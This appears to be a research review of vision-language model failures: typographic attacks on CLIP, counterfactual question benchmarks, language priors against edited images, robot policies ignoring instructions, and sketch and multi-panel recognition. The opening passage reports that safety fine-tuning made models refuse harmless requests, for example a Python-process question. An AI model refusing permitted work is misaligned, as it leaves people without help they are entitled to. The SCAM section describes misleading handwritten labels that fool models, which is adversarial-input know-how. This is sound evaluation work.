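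The average score on three tests of visual ability also fell, from 64.3% to 42.3%. Nearly all of that drop came from MME, the yes/no benchmark, which fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would score far higher than 2%, so the model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format, and may not have lost much visual ability.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for needless refusals, based on experiments with language models. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" therefore also makes it more likely to refuse the question about the Python process.

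The repair also works on newer models if the examples cover the right form of answer. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals in both forms and on harmless examples. Refusals of harmful requests for points and boxes rose from 9.7% to 96.5%. When they left out all the safety examples that asked for points or boxes, the rate was 1.8%, lower than before the safety training.

The full mixture raised needless refusals on MOSSBench, a separate test with harmless image questions, from 15.3% to 24.7%. Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard training caused a much larger increase on the same test, from 21% to 95% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

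### Why a printed word counts as evidence

CLIP learned to match web images with their captions, and the words visible in those images usually agree with the picture. For example, a tin labelled "soup" contains soup, and its caption probably includes the word, so reading the label is an easy way to pick the right caption out of a batch. The training loss rewards the correct match whether CLIP recognised the object or read the word, so a picture of a taxi and a picture of the word "taxi" can both end up with vectors close to the caption "taxi".

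When the word "taxi" appears beside a clock in an image, the word and the object give a model conflicting evidence about what the image shows. *QuISE* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with showing in 2021 that misleading labels could make CLIP classify an image by the label instead of the pictured object. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked this in 2022 to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts.

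Training data affects how strongly printed words mislead a model. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders of the same design on photographs containing misleading notes. An encoder trained on a large web collection identified 88.7% of the objects correctly. Another, trained only on image-caption pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had scored as good matches, identified 71.2%. CLIP probably gives high scores to images whose printed words repeat the caption, so an encoder trained on data it filtered may also learn to rely on text. The filter changes the training set in other ways too, so this comparison can't prove that explanation.

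### How often do misleading labels work?

The SCAM benchmark has 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or short phrase. The photographs show 660 different objects and 206 different words or phrases. As a matched control, Westerhoff and colleagues covered the writing with the note's colour and left everything else unchanged. They asked each multimodal model to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

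| Model | Writing covered | Misleading word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in these LLaVA models, alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across the twelve multimodal models in the comparison, average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 72.0%. This drop is close to the 26-point average for 99 encoders tested alone, a figure that *Not What You Asked For* (2026) repeats in its study of misleading stickers and household robots.

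The two LLaVA models use the same encoder, but the one with the larger language model did much better. The encoder must therefore preserve enough information about both the object and the note for a stronger language model to tell them apart. Size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.0%. Changing the encoder isn't an easy fix either. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that had resisted misleading words better, they saw no clear gain in robustness, and overall performance fell.

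The questions may exaggerate the problem, because they offer the misleading word as one of only two answers. A model asked for a free description might never mention it. Digitally added words and handwriting had similar average scores, and Westerhoff and colleagues say the digital version is a reliable substitute. But for multimodal models, the two versions often worked on different photographs. On average, only 62% of the photographs on which handwriting succeeded also misled the model with digital text, compared with 95% for the encoders.

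The newest model in the comparison dates from May 2025, and there seem to be no published SCAM results for the leading models of 2026. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of six models, including current ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The test uses 300 images in which sharp outlines spell one phrase and soft shading spells another in the same place. Ten people read both phrases correctly in 96.0% of the images. The models usually read the outlined phrase but never got more than 1% of the shaded phrases exactly right, even when told where to look.

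When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read at least 93.7% of the shaded phrases. So they could read the shaded text, but not when sharper text was on top of it. The experiment doesn't show whether a misleading label would make the models misidentify an object, because both layers were text. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that stamps and watermarks on real documents could cause similar errors, but they haven't tested any.

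## Why do counterfactual instructions break correct answers?

Suppose a photograph shows two cats on a sofa and a third on a television screen. A model may correctly answer "three" when asked how many cats there are, and still answer "three" when asked how many there would be if the TV was off. The second question is a counterfactual instruction: it states a change to the scene and asks what would then be true. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from questions like this in *What If the TV Was Off?*

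A question with a false premise is different because it assumes something untrue about the picture as it stands. Tu and colleagues asked how many unicorns were in a photograph of a yard that contained none. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 both answered two.

An image can also contradict common knowledge, such as a realistic picture of a five-legged puma shown with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" Researchers often call this a counterfactual image, although it requires nearly the opposite skill. The model has to stick to what the image shows, whereas the question about the TV requires it to depart from the image.

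To answer a counterfactual question, a model must read the scene, apply the stated change, and work out the result. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 counted two motorbikes in a picture of four. Asked how many there would be if one more was added, it answered three, so its addition was right but it had misread the picture. CogVLM counted three when asked directly, but counted four when asked the counterfactual question and correctly answered five. A score on counterfactual questions alone therefore combines errors in reading the picture with errors in reasoning, and only a comparison with answers to the plain question can begin to separate them.

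### Results on C-VQA

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, C-VQA, pairs plain questions about 3,144 photographs from VQA-v2 with counterfactual versions. In 1,150 pairs, the added clause changes a count directly, as in "if two were removed". In another 864, it changes the count indirectly, as in the question about the TV. The other 1,130 are yes/no questions, such as "Would the cat be asleep if it was woken up?" ChatGPT drafted most of the direct and yes/no questions, people wrote the indirect ones, and at least two people checked each item. The correct answer to 55% of the counterfactual yes/no questions is "no", so a model that always gave the same answer would score at most 55% on them.

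Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the plain questions, then on the counterfactual ones.

| Model | Direct counting | Indirect counting | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (7B) | 38.8% → 38.8% | 42.0% → 37.5% | 60.7% → 55.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 62.0% → 41.0% | 66.4% → 41.2% | 88.0% → 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 64.5% → 30.1% | 64.2% → 30.2% | 83.9% → 50.4% |
| InstructBLIP (FlanT5-XXL) | 57.7% → 42.1% | 58.9% → 43.8% | 83.1% → 73.9% |
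| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1% → 30.7% | 69.2% → 29.4% | 88.1% → 49.3% |
| ViperGPT | 83.8% → 71.4% | 78.6% → 30.2% | 95.0% → 28.2% |
| GPT-4V (random 10% of questions) | 50.4% → 14.6% | 56.8% → 40.7% | 65.9% → 48.0% |

The losses are large. On direct counting, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 62.0% to 41.0%, so it must have lost at least a third of its correct answers. The first LLaVA lost nothing there, but it had less to lose. (Its 13-billion-parameter version also has identical scores before and after, 31.2%, which is an odd coincidence and might be a mistake in the table.)

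The two InstructBLIP models use the same type of vision encoder but different language models. On yes/no questions, the one built on Vicuna-7B lost 33.5 points and the one built on FlanT5-XXL lost 9.2. The language model therefore seems to matter a lot, although Vicuna-7B and FlanT5-XXL also differ in size.

Zhang and colleagues argue that questions with more reasoning steps cause larger drops. Their table doesn't really support this for the twelve ordinary multimodal models they tested, whose average drops were 19.3 points for direct counting, 20.6 for indirect counting and 20.0 for yes/no questions. If imagining a dark television screen were the main difficulty, the drop for indirect questions should have been noticeably larger. A clause that calls for simple subtraction lowered these models' scores by about as much.

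The argument better fits ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a short program that calls separate vision tools. A program can easily subtract two from a count, and ViperGPT lost only 12.4 points on direct counting, compared with 48.4 on indirect counting. It scored 28.2% on the yes/no questions, far below what guessing would get. The clause in these questions usually reverses the answer, so a program that ignores it will usually be wrong.

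GPT-4V's results are harder to interpret. Its score dropped most on direct counting, apparently the easiest type of question, and it scored below LLaVA-1.5 on the plain questions too. The way it phrased its answers may have affected the scoring, but there is no breakdown of its errors.

Adding "Let's think step by step" improved none of the four models tested with it by more than about a point, and it cut InstructBLIP's score on counterfactual direct-counting questions from 41.7% to 34.2%. We can learn very little about counterfactuals from another 3,000 questions about computer-generated flowers and dots, because the three models with published scores were near or below chance even on the versions without a counterfactual.

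### Unusual photographs and unusual questions

Tu and colleagues used the same kind of clause in questions about unusual photographs. OODCV-VQA contains plain questions about the photographs, and OODCV-Counterfactual adds a condition to the questions. The team concluded that models cope better with unusual images than with unusual text.

| Model | Yes/no | Counting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 100.0% → 2.1% | 30.9% → 29.5% | 54.8% → 20.0% |
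| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) | 56.1% → 66.3% | 31.4% → 42.3% | 40.0% → 50.6% |
| LLaVA (Vicuna-7B) | 98.4% → 93.3% | 33.8% → 43.5% | 56.2% → 60.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 99.8% → 62.4% | 56.8% → 39.9% | 71.8% → 47.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 95.8% → 98.6% | 65.6% → 34.4% | 76.1% → 56.7% |
| CogVLM | 98.0% → 53.8% | 64.3% → 41.0% | 76.0% → 45.4% |
| Mean of all 20 open models | 93.7% → 60.2% | 45.2% → 35.5% | 62.0% → 44.3% |

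Tu and colleagues report an average overall drop of 17.1 points, close to the 17.7 given by the scores they print for the open models. They also write that every model got worse, but two improved overall. The larger MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna gained 10.7 points, and the smaller of the first LLaVA models gained 4.6.

The yes/no questions account for most of the average drop, but they are the weakest part of the test because "yes" is always right on the plain set and always wrong on the variant. Many models tend to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, so a high score on the plain questions may reflect this yes-bias rather than an ability to recognise objects in odd poses or bad weather.

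One way to detect this is to add a model's two yes/no scores. A model that answers "yes" equally often on both sets totals about 100, regardless of how often it says "yes", and a perfect model totals 200. PandaGPT totals 102 and Fuyu 100, and Tu and colleagues say that both default to "yes". The smaller MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna totals 98, so its answers may also have had little to do with the questions.

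Even a perfect score of 200 wouldn't prove that a model had used the image. The plain questions begin with "Is there" and the counterfactual ones with "Would there be", so a program that answered "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second would get everything right without the images. Qwen-VL-Chat's 95.8% and 98.6% are therefore weak evidence that it can reason about changed scenes.

The appendix seems to contradict this account of the answer key. It lists four conditions meant to produce the answer "yes", including "if someone has added one". But few if any of these conditions probably reached the final dataset, because PandaGPT nearly always answered "yes" and scored only 2.1% on the counterfactual questions. If "yes" had been the correct answer to half of them, it would have scored close to 50%.

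The counting questions provide better evidence that the clauses cause errors, particularly for the stronger models. Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy fell by 31 points. The average drop was only 9.7 points, and part of it may occur because "zero" is correct less often on the variant. A model that says "zero" too often would then lose points even if the clause didn't confuse it. The average model beat always answering "zero" by 13.6 points on the plain set and by 10.4 points on the variant.

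The clauses also make many questions harder, because the model has to count and then add or subtract. The main results combine these questions with ones whose condition changes nothing, so they can't show whether errors come from unfamiliar wording or extra arithmetic. Tu and colleagues note that every model scored at least 5 points lower when counting objects in the unusual photographs than in VQA-v2. The comparison uses different image collections, but it gives little reason to think unusual images are easy. The clauses do seem to cause errors, but the claim that text is a bigger problem than images remains unproven.

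GPT-4V's overall score fell from 80.6% to 69.0%, and its counting score fell from 71.2% to 57.1%. It answered only about 100 selected questions from each dataset, and Tu and colleagues don't describe them as matched pairs. The selection rule required questions that all four InstructBLIP models had missed, but the models can't have missed every question used. Judging from its scores, GPT-4V answered roughly 30 plain yes/no questions, and one of the InstructBLIP models missed only about one in a thousand questions of that type. The 11.6-point drop is therefore only a rough indication of the effect.

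### Do newer models handle stated changes better?

There seem to be no published C-VQA or OODCV-Counterfactual scores for 2026 models. The closest recent test is *DMC-CF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), which evaluated newer models on counterfactual questions about 1,614 real video clips. The clips average about nine seconds and show events with a clear cause. For example, if a clip shows a block sliding to a halt on a rough board, a question might ask whether the block would keep sliding if the board were perfectly smooth. Harder questions include two hypothetical conditions.

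The DMC-CF results separate questions by their correct answer, which makes any bias towards "yes" or "no" visible.

| Model | One condition: "yes" | One condition: "no" | Two conditions: "yes" | Two conditions: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 73.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 84.4% | 80.2% | 71.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 4 | 72.6% | 85.0% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.9% | 90.5% | 61.2% | 49.3% |
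| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 42.8% | 92.4% | 28.5% | 68.1% |

With one condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on both "yes" and "no" answers. Qwen3-VL Instruct leans heavily towards "no", the opposite of the usual bias. The benchmark's designers suggest that it may be answering "no" whenever a condition conflicts with the video. Someone who read only the "no" column would take its 92.4% for the best result in the table.

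With two conditions, overall accuracy is between 48.4% and 63.3%, and guessing would give about 50%. The answer key for these questions is less reliable, because people wrote the original one-condition questions, while a multimodal model built the cause-and-effect diagrams that determine the two-condition answers. Human raters checked 50 examples for how much each question depended on the video and whether it contained invented content. They did not rate whether the official answer was correct, so some of the models' answers may have been wrongly marked as mistakes.

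The comparison between companies isn't quite fair either, because Gemini and Qwen received the video, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 received one frame every two seconds, or about five frames for a typical clip. DMC-CF also has no matching questions about what actually happened, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the counterfactual change.

### When common knowledge outweighs the picture

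An edited image puts a model's expectations in conflict with what it sees. Dogs nearly always have four legs, in text and in photographs, so "four" is a good guess before looking. In terms of probability,

p(answer | image, question) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(image | answer, question).

The first factor on the right is the language prior. If it makes "four" a thousand times as likely as "five", the image has to favour "five" by more than a thousand to one to change the answer. Models don't calculate the two factors separately, but the formula shows how a model could detect a fifth leg and still answer "four".

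In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models on altered images of animals, logos, flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The models answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered images, but averaged 17.1% accuracy on the altered ones and 2.1% on animals with an extra leg. About 76% of all their answers matched the usual or expected answer.

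Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy fell from 100% on the original images to 25.1% on the altered ones. As with Tu and colleagues' questions, the right answer changes from "yes" to "no", so a bias toward answering "yes" could explain part of the drop, but it can't explain the counting results, where the models had to give a number.

Some of the altered images may be hard for people too. Under time limits, people scored between about 45% and 96%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, has better controls. It contains 554 pairs of generated images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears, and it leaves out yes/no questions to avoid bias towards answering "yes". With four answers to choose from, people scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered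 ones. These scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per image, so a typical individual would probably do somewhat worse.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 96.9% to 47.5%. Two open models did better on the altered images, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored below both. In 77% of the errors, the model gave the usual count. Models were more likely to miss a removed part than an added one, giving the usual count for about two-thirds of removals and between 22% and 36% of additions.

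Poor counting is still part of the problem, since accuracy on the altered images fell from 69% for a count of two to 20% for seven or more. But poor counting alone should produce more evenly spread wrong answers.

### Does the model see the change?

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the number of legs from the vectors that vision encoders produce, and it was right 95.3% of the time, so the encoders had kept the information. This result presumably comes from open models, since commercial models' encoders aren't public, and it may not apply to the five models in the main test.

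The errors also appear related to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly a language model draws on each visual token. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave 35.2% more attention to the altered parts than when it was wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues then increased attention to those parts in 14 open models. Average accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model. This supports their view that models underuse visual information, but it leaves most of the errors unexplained.

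The familiar object in the picture seems to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues got a larger gain, from 17.1% to 38.1%, by removing the background, though for some of the drawn patterns this changed the image substantially. "Language prior" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because recognising the picture can be enough to trigger the usual answer.

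Alzahrani and colleagues raised the models' average score from 49.5% to 53.8% by telling them that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Letting four models reason before answering added 3.8 points. In Vo and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning raised accuracy on some questions to about 40%, but even longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Training on altered images might raise accuracy more than either kind of prompt.

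Some image edits change the correct answer without creating anything as strange as a five-legged puma. In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) edited images from two public reasoning benchmarks so that a different answer option became correct. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 82.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 78.3% to 60.4% for InternVL3-78B. These drops are much smaller than the drops on images of impossible animals, perhaps because many of the edited scenes conflict less with common knowledge.

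When Gemini answered an original question correctly but the edited version incorrectly, it repeated its original answer 86.4% of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that models may be recalling answers from training, which is possible because the original questions were public. But a model that overlooked the edit would also repeat its answer. On 91 separate questions about what had changed, Gemini scored 41.8% and the best model 50.5%, so poor perception could explain many of the repeats.

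### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Models that control robots, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can make the reverse mistake and give a familiar scene more weight than the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs simulated scenes from their training with instructions for different tasks. The instructions are ordinary requests, not hypotheticals, and might ask the robot to pick up an object that had always been in the background.

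| Robot model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots in the last column completed a task, but not the one in the instruction, so clumsiness can't explain those results. In the original tests, π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time with instructions and 51.7% without them. Where all the training tasks shared one scene, its success without instructions was only 10.2%, because the scene gave no clue to which task was wanted and the model needed the instruction.

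Fang and colleagues also removed the object that the old task required, and average success on the new instructions rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Removing the background similarly helped models to count. In both cases, taking away a familiar cue weakened the habitual response.

Their remedy calculates two movements, a_scene from the images alone and a_full from the images and the instruction, and exaggerates the difference between them:

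a = a_scene + ω(a_full − a_scene).

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than usual. When a separately trained model supplied a_scene, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, but it still completed the old task in 36.2% of trials.

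## Why are sketches harder to recognise than photographs?

A photograph of a giraffe shows a patterned coat, colours, shadows and probably some trees. A pencil sketch omits nearly all of that and leaves an outline, a few parts and their arrangement. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, 2026) describes a sketch as the strokes someone judged to be enough for recognition.

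A model may misread a sketch because it lacks detail the model needs, or because the model's training data included few drawings. The sketch may also be so poor that people couldn't recognise it either.

Line drawings also give a vision encoder very little information in any one place. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336-pixel image into 576 patches, and a thinly drawn circle 240 pixels across crosses only about 69 of them, leaving the rest blank. A patch of photographed giraffe skin is a strong clue on its own, but a short piece of curve could belong to almost anything, so the encoder has to combine many patches to recognise the shape.

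### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Research on older image classifiers offers an explanation. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard classifiers of the time, recognise objects mainly by their surface patterns. They made greyscale, silhouette and edge-drawing versions of photographs of single objects in 16 categories, such as cats, cars and bottles. People and four networks then classified the same pictures.

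People and networks both did almost perfectly on the colour and greyscale photographs. The networks fell well behind people on the silhouettes and further behind on the edge drawings. The comparison is well controlled, with the same objects in every version and a human baseline. The researchers kept only photographs that all four networks had classified correctly, which could exaggerate any later drop, but the greyscale results suggest that this had little effect.

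As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the networks had never encountered drawings in training, so the unfamiliar style could explain the drop as well as the missing texture could. They therefore made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They measured

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

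ignoring answers that matched neither. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, so it usually answered "elephant".

Networks may rely on texture because it is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without knowing how they were arranged, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 on copies of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, raised its shape bias to 81%.

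Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise serious objections to the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. Some "textures" also contain shapes. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), every model tested became more shape-biased as the background texture became fainter, which supports the first objection.

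Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt local shape, smoothed the image to reduce texture, or removed its colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

| | Tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
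| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The shuffling hurt ResNet-50 far more than the smoothing did, so it seems to depend heavily on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. This is evidence against the idea that it mostly uses texture. But by the researchers' measure, the smoothing left about half of the texture, and the colours and background stayed largely intact. A line drawing removes much more, so we can't infer from CLIP's 94.9% how well it would recognise one. Reliance on local shape could also make sketches harder to recognise, because a few pencil strokes may look little like a photographed ear.

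### Do models trained on captions rely more on shape?

CLIP's results in the table are close to those of people, and it also scores higher than ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, report a shape bias of about 60% for the CLIP encoder common in multimodal models. The multimodal models they tested had shape biases of 52.9% to 73.8% when they had to choose one of the 16 categories, still far below that of people. Training on image-text pairs may explain the improvement over ResNet-50, but CLIP also has a different architecture and was trained on much more data.

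The language model has some influence on the choice between shape and texture. LLaVA-1.5 13B had a shape bias 4.2 points higher than its encoder's, while LLaVA-NeXT 34B, built on the same encoder, had a bias 3.9 points lower than the encoder's. Gavrikov and colleagues could move one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing the prompt. Most of the movement was towards texture, because asking for the shape often gave much the same result as a neutral question.

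None of these scores directly predicts performance on sketches. Shape bias measures whether a model relies on shape or texture when the two conflict, and a plain line drawing has no misleading texture. A model could therefore recognise outlines well even if it prefers texture whenever texture is available, or badly even if it prefers shape.

### Have the models seen too few drawings?

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M, a large web collection used to train CLIP models, are sketches, paintings, clip art or other "renditions". That is about 16 million images. In ImageNet's training set, the share is at least 0.4%. CLIP may therefore do well on sketches partly because it has trained on many similar pictures.

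Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural, and it did noticeably worse on renditions, so familiarity with drawings clearly helps. But they define renditions largely by their flat or simplified textures, so removing them from the training data also removes the images most likely to teach a model to recognise objects without relying on texture. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of an unfamiliar style from that of missing texture.

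Training on related styles can partly make up for a lack of sketches in the training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), CLIP handled an unseen style better when it had trained on a wider range of other styles, and clip art helped most with sketches. It still did worse than a model that had trained on similar examples.

More training data also seems to help models join up broken outlines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Herzog and Schrimpf, 2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 vision models on objects drawn as fragments of contour. People did well even when little of the contour remained, while most models barely beat chance. Only models trained on about five billion examples began to approach human performance. Scale might explain this, but so might exposure to renditions, since the models would have trained on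 nearly 400 million of them if their data contained renditions at the rate found in LAION-200M.

A multimodal model may need more than an encoder trained on drawings, because it also has to learn to answer questions about them. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) attribute multimodal models' poor performance on sketches to the lack of a large dataset that combines sketches, photographs and written instructions.

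### What Sketchy-VQA measured

The 2,000 sketches in Sketchy-VQA come from a collection of labelled drawings that Eitz, Hays and Alexa published in 2012. Tu and colleagues ask only whether a named object is present, so their yes/no questions don't test whether a model can count objects or find their parts. One of the three question templates, "Is there a sketchy {} in the picture?", is worded oddly enough to cause some errors by itself.

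The paper concludes that multimodal models, from early ones such as MiniGPT-4 to the then-recent Fuyu, struggle with sketches. Those built on stronger language models generally did better. But without a comparison with photographs of the same objects, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the drawings.

GPT-4V's result is even harder to interpret, because it answered only questions that InstructBLIP had got wrong. The best F1 score, apparently GPT-4V's on these questions, was below 70%. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". That is 46% when p is 30%, 67% when p is 50% and 82% when p is 70%. Selecting questions by InstructBLIP's mistakes could have raised or lowered p, so a score just under 70% might be good or poor.

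Tu and colleagues also say that GPT-4V excels at sketches that InstructBLIP struggles with. The way the questions were selected almost guarantees this result, because InstructBLIP got every one of them wrong and flipping a coin would have scored about 50%.

### Are rare names the same as rare objects?

Sketchy-Challenging replaces the collection's 50 most frequent object names with its 50 least frequent. The average F1 score was 4.4 points lower on this variant, and Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker associations with less familiar concepts.

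The word lists make that doubtful, because they sort objects by how often their names appear in text, which is only loosely related to how often the objects appear in pictures. The "rare" list includes toothbrush, carrot, giraffe, hamburger and squirrel, all of which are familiar and often photographed. The common list includes angel, satellite and "present", which is a frequent word largely because of its other meanings.

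The variant doesn't test drawing style either, since both sets come from the same collection. It changes the words, the objects and the particular drawings at the same time. Some objects are easier to draw recognisably than others. A giraffe can be recognised by its long neck, for example, while a sketch of a bush could be mistaken for a cloud.

The effect of vocabulary would be easy to test separately. "Eyeglasses" and "motorbike" are on the rare list, so researchers could show a model the same sketches and ask about "glasses" and "motorcycle" instead. They would also need photographs of the objects on both lists to find out whether unfamiliar objects are especially hard to recognise as sketches. If the rare list caused a 4.4-point drop with photographs too, the loss would have little to do with sketches.

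### Photographs and sketches with newer models

In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison for more recent multimodal models. They gave each model a list of possible categories and asked it to classify images from ImageNet and from ImageNet-Sketch, a separate collection of drawings.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Drop in points |
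|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 67.3% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 69.4% | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 57.2% | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 57.4% | 5 |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 45.2% | 11 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 55.5% | 51.2% | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 49.2% | 47.1% | 2 |
| OpenCLIP H, used as a classifier | 84.4% | 73.2% | 11 |

All the models did worse on sketches, but the seven multimodal models lost only 7.8 points on average. The differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o classified sketches more accurately than Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified photographs.

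The two collections contain different pictures, so the drop may partly reflect differences in subject or image quality. Such comparisons can be misleading. For example, six of the seven multimodal models scored higher on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, than on photographs, probably because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Ramachandran and colleagues also put several images in each request to save money, which lowered o4-mini's scores in particular. They report no human scores for these images.

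There seems to be no published test in which the leading models of 2026 and a group of people name the same objects in photographs and sketches, nor a comparable test for hand-drawn diagrams. The 2025 results suggest that sketches cause a moderate loss of accuracy, and nobody seems to have measured whether it has since disappeared.

### Finding the parts of a sketched object

A model can name a sketched aeroplane correctly and still be wrong about where its wing is. Utintu and colleagues studied this by measuring how strongly open models attend to each region of an image when asked to locate a part. In a pilot study, they started with photographs, removed the colour, and then used computer-generated sketches at three levels of increasing sparsity. Accuracy fell substantially over these steps, while the models' attention stayed almost as concentrated but was more often in the wrong place.

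On human sketches, LLaVA-1.5 13B's strongest attention landed on the correct part 46% of the time. CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects, scored 56%. However, attention is only an indirect measure of what a model will answer. When the researchers switched off the three attention components they had most often selected for locating parts, LLaVA's accuracy at judging which side of a sketch a part was on barely changed.

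Another of their tests included small versions of recent commercial models. Each model received a sketch, the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and had to put the parts in the order in which someone had drawn them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an average similarity to the human order of 0.89 out of 1. But an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 0.84 with the real sketch, 0.84 with a blank canvas and 0.86 with no image, so the names of the parts were enough to guess the order. Utintu and colleagues didn't test the commercial models without the sketch, so those models' scores aren't evidence that they used the drawings.

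When asked about parts that weren't in a sketch, models gave confident but nonsensical answers, such as "The bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing." The sketches may not be the cause, since models also reported unicorns in a photograph that had none.

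## Why is a picture harder to read inside a panel layout?

A multi-panel image, such as a poster, a comic page or a web page with thumbnails, combines several separate pictures. Most people read these easily, but multimodal models often don't. *Muffin or Chihuahua?* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4V could tell a muffin from a chihuahua in a single picture but struggled with the same content in a multi-panel image.

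One possible reason is that the picture gets fewer pixels. Suppose it takes up 200 by 200 pixels of a 1,000 by 1,000 poster. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the poster to 336 pixels across, so the picture is about 67 pixels wide and covers roughly 23 of the 576 patches. If the picture were shown alone, it would fill all 576.

The neighbouring pictures may also interfere, for example by drawing attention away from the right one. Or the model may recognise everything on the poster but fail at binding, which here means connecting each object to its position. It might then report that the dog in the top right corner is in the top left. Higher resolution would help with missing pixels, but not necessarily with interference or binding.

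### How MultipanelVQA works

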